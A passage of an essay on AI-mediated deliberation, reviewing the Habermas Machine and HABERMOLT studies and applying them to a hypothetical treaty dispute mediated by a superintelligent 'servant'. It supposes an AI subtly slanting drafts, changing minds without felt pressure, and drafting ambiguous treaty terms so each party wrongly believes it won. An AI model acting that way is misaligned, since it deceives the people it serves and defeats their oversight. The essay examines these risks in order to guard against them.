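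Some of these criticisms are less serious. As Palomo Hernández admits, people could choose their own questions and still use the system. He also criticises it for adding up how much each person likes each statement, but a 2022 predecessor did that, and the 2024 system uses rankings. The developers explain in their 2026 discussion that adding up preferences requires a questionable comparison of how strongly different people feel, and rewards anyone who exaggerates.

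The developers reply to the main objection by saying that "common ground" need not mean sharing an opinion. A group can accept a statement for the purposes of discussion, or agree on where it disagrees, and then vote or negotiate. They describe the AI's statements as proposals that people may reject, and say the AI should never manipulate participants into agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise notes that designers could prompt the system to highlight areas of disagreement.

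This is a good answer about what the technology could do, but the published system was set up to look for agreement. Even if participants gave every statement a low rating, one would still win. That would be a serious fault in the dispute over the sky, because B's veto means little unless "no agreement" is a possible outcome. The servant should be able to report that A wants the project, B doesn't, and no draft has changed that.

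### When an AI also speaks for the participants

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that takes the Habermas Machine's idea further. One of the site's creators, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the earlier system. Each user has an AI representative that interviews them and keeps written notes on their views. The representative can join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank the proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings. Users can edit or withdraw anything their representative has submitted, and the site then recalculates the result.

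This resembles the right to reopen an agreement, but few people used it. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the site, only eight ever revised one, even though the site sends a weekly email highlighting the action most likely to misrepresent the user. Some users may have been satisfied, and others may never have looked. A government would probably pay more attention to a treaty than people do to a website, but the result supports making B's consent lapse unless its ministers renew it.

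The representatives may also have replaced some of their users' opinions with their own habits. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that representatives wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, A and B could appear to agree because similar AIs had described their views.

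When a user changes an opinion, the site also can't distinguish a correction of the representative's mistake from a change of heart after reading the group statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. B's recorder should ask the same question whenever B amends the record of its original aims, because a correction makes the record more accurate, but a change of heart may be evidence of the servant's influence.

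Habermolt also shows how easily agreement can become vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method represented users' views best, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single AI asked to write something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented users less well. A and B might both endorse a statement that they want "a stable climate and secure harvests" and still disagree completely about the sky.

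### What would change with a far more capable system

Some of the reassuring findings depend on the Habermas Machine's limited abilities. According to the developers' 2026 discussion, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Those reports are useful evidence about a system that writes one short paragraph at a time, but they would reveal little about a superintelligence, which could probably change people's minds without making them feel pressured.

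The treatment of minorities might not carry over either. The Schulze method picks any statement that a majority prefers to each alternative, so three people out of five can decide the result. The 2023 system may have protected minorities partly because its drafts were moderate and its predictions imperfect. A better predictor could find the statement that gives the minority as little as possible and still wins. The finding of no detectable political slant also comes from one set of models, and a more capable system could slant a text in ways the researchers' measure would miss.

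Showing everyone the same text would still help, but less. A superintelligent servant could write a treaty that bans "significant harm to the monsoon", knowing that A will read this as a 30% loss of rain and B as a 5% loss. Both would sign, each believing it had won. Before signing, A and B should separately write down what they think every important term requires, then compare answers.

Other features limit what the system can do no matter how capable it is, and the commanders could impose them on a servant. The servant would receive written submissions, publish one set of drafts to everyone, and stop after two rounds, and it would hold no private conversations. It could still slant the drafts, but it would have far fewer chances to influence B than in a summer of private sessions.

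The Habermas Machine's developers speculate that AI mediation could help several countries agree on the text of international regulations. All of the countries would first have to accept its use, and the AI might handle only the opening phase, leaving the higher-stakes details to ordinary diplomacy. The system assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, but real negotiators would have reasons to lie that the volunteers in the experiments lacked. The developers also warn that some people could learn through repeated use how to manipulate the result. If B learned that harsh critiques move the revised draft towards the minority's view, it would write harsher ones, and A would soon do the same.
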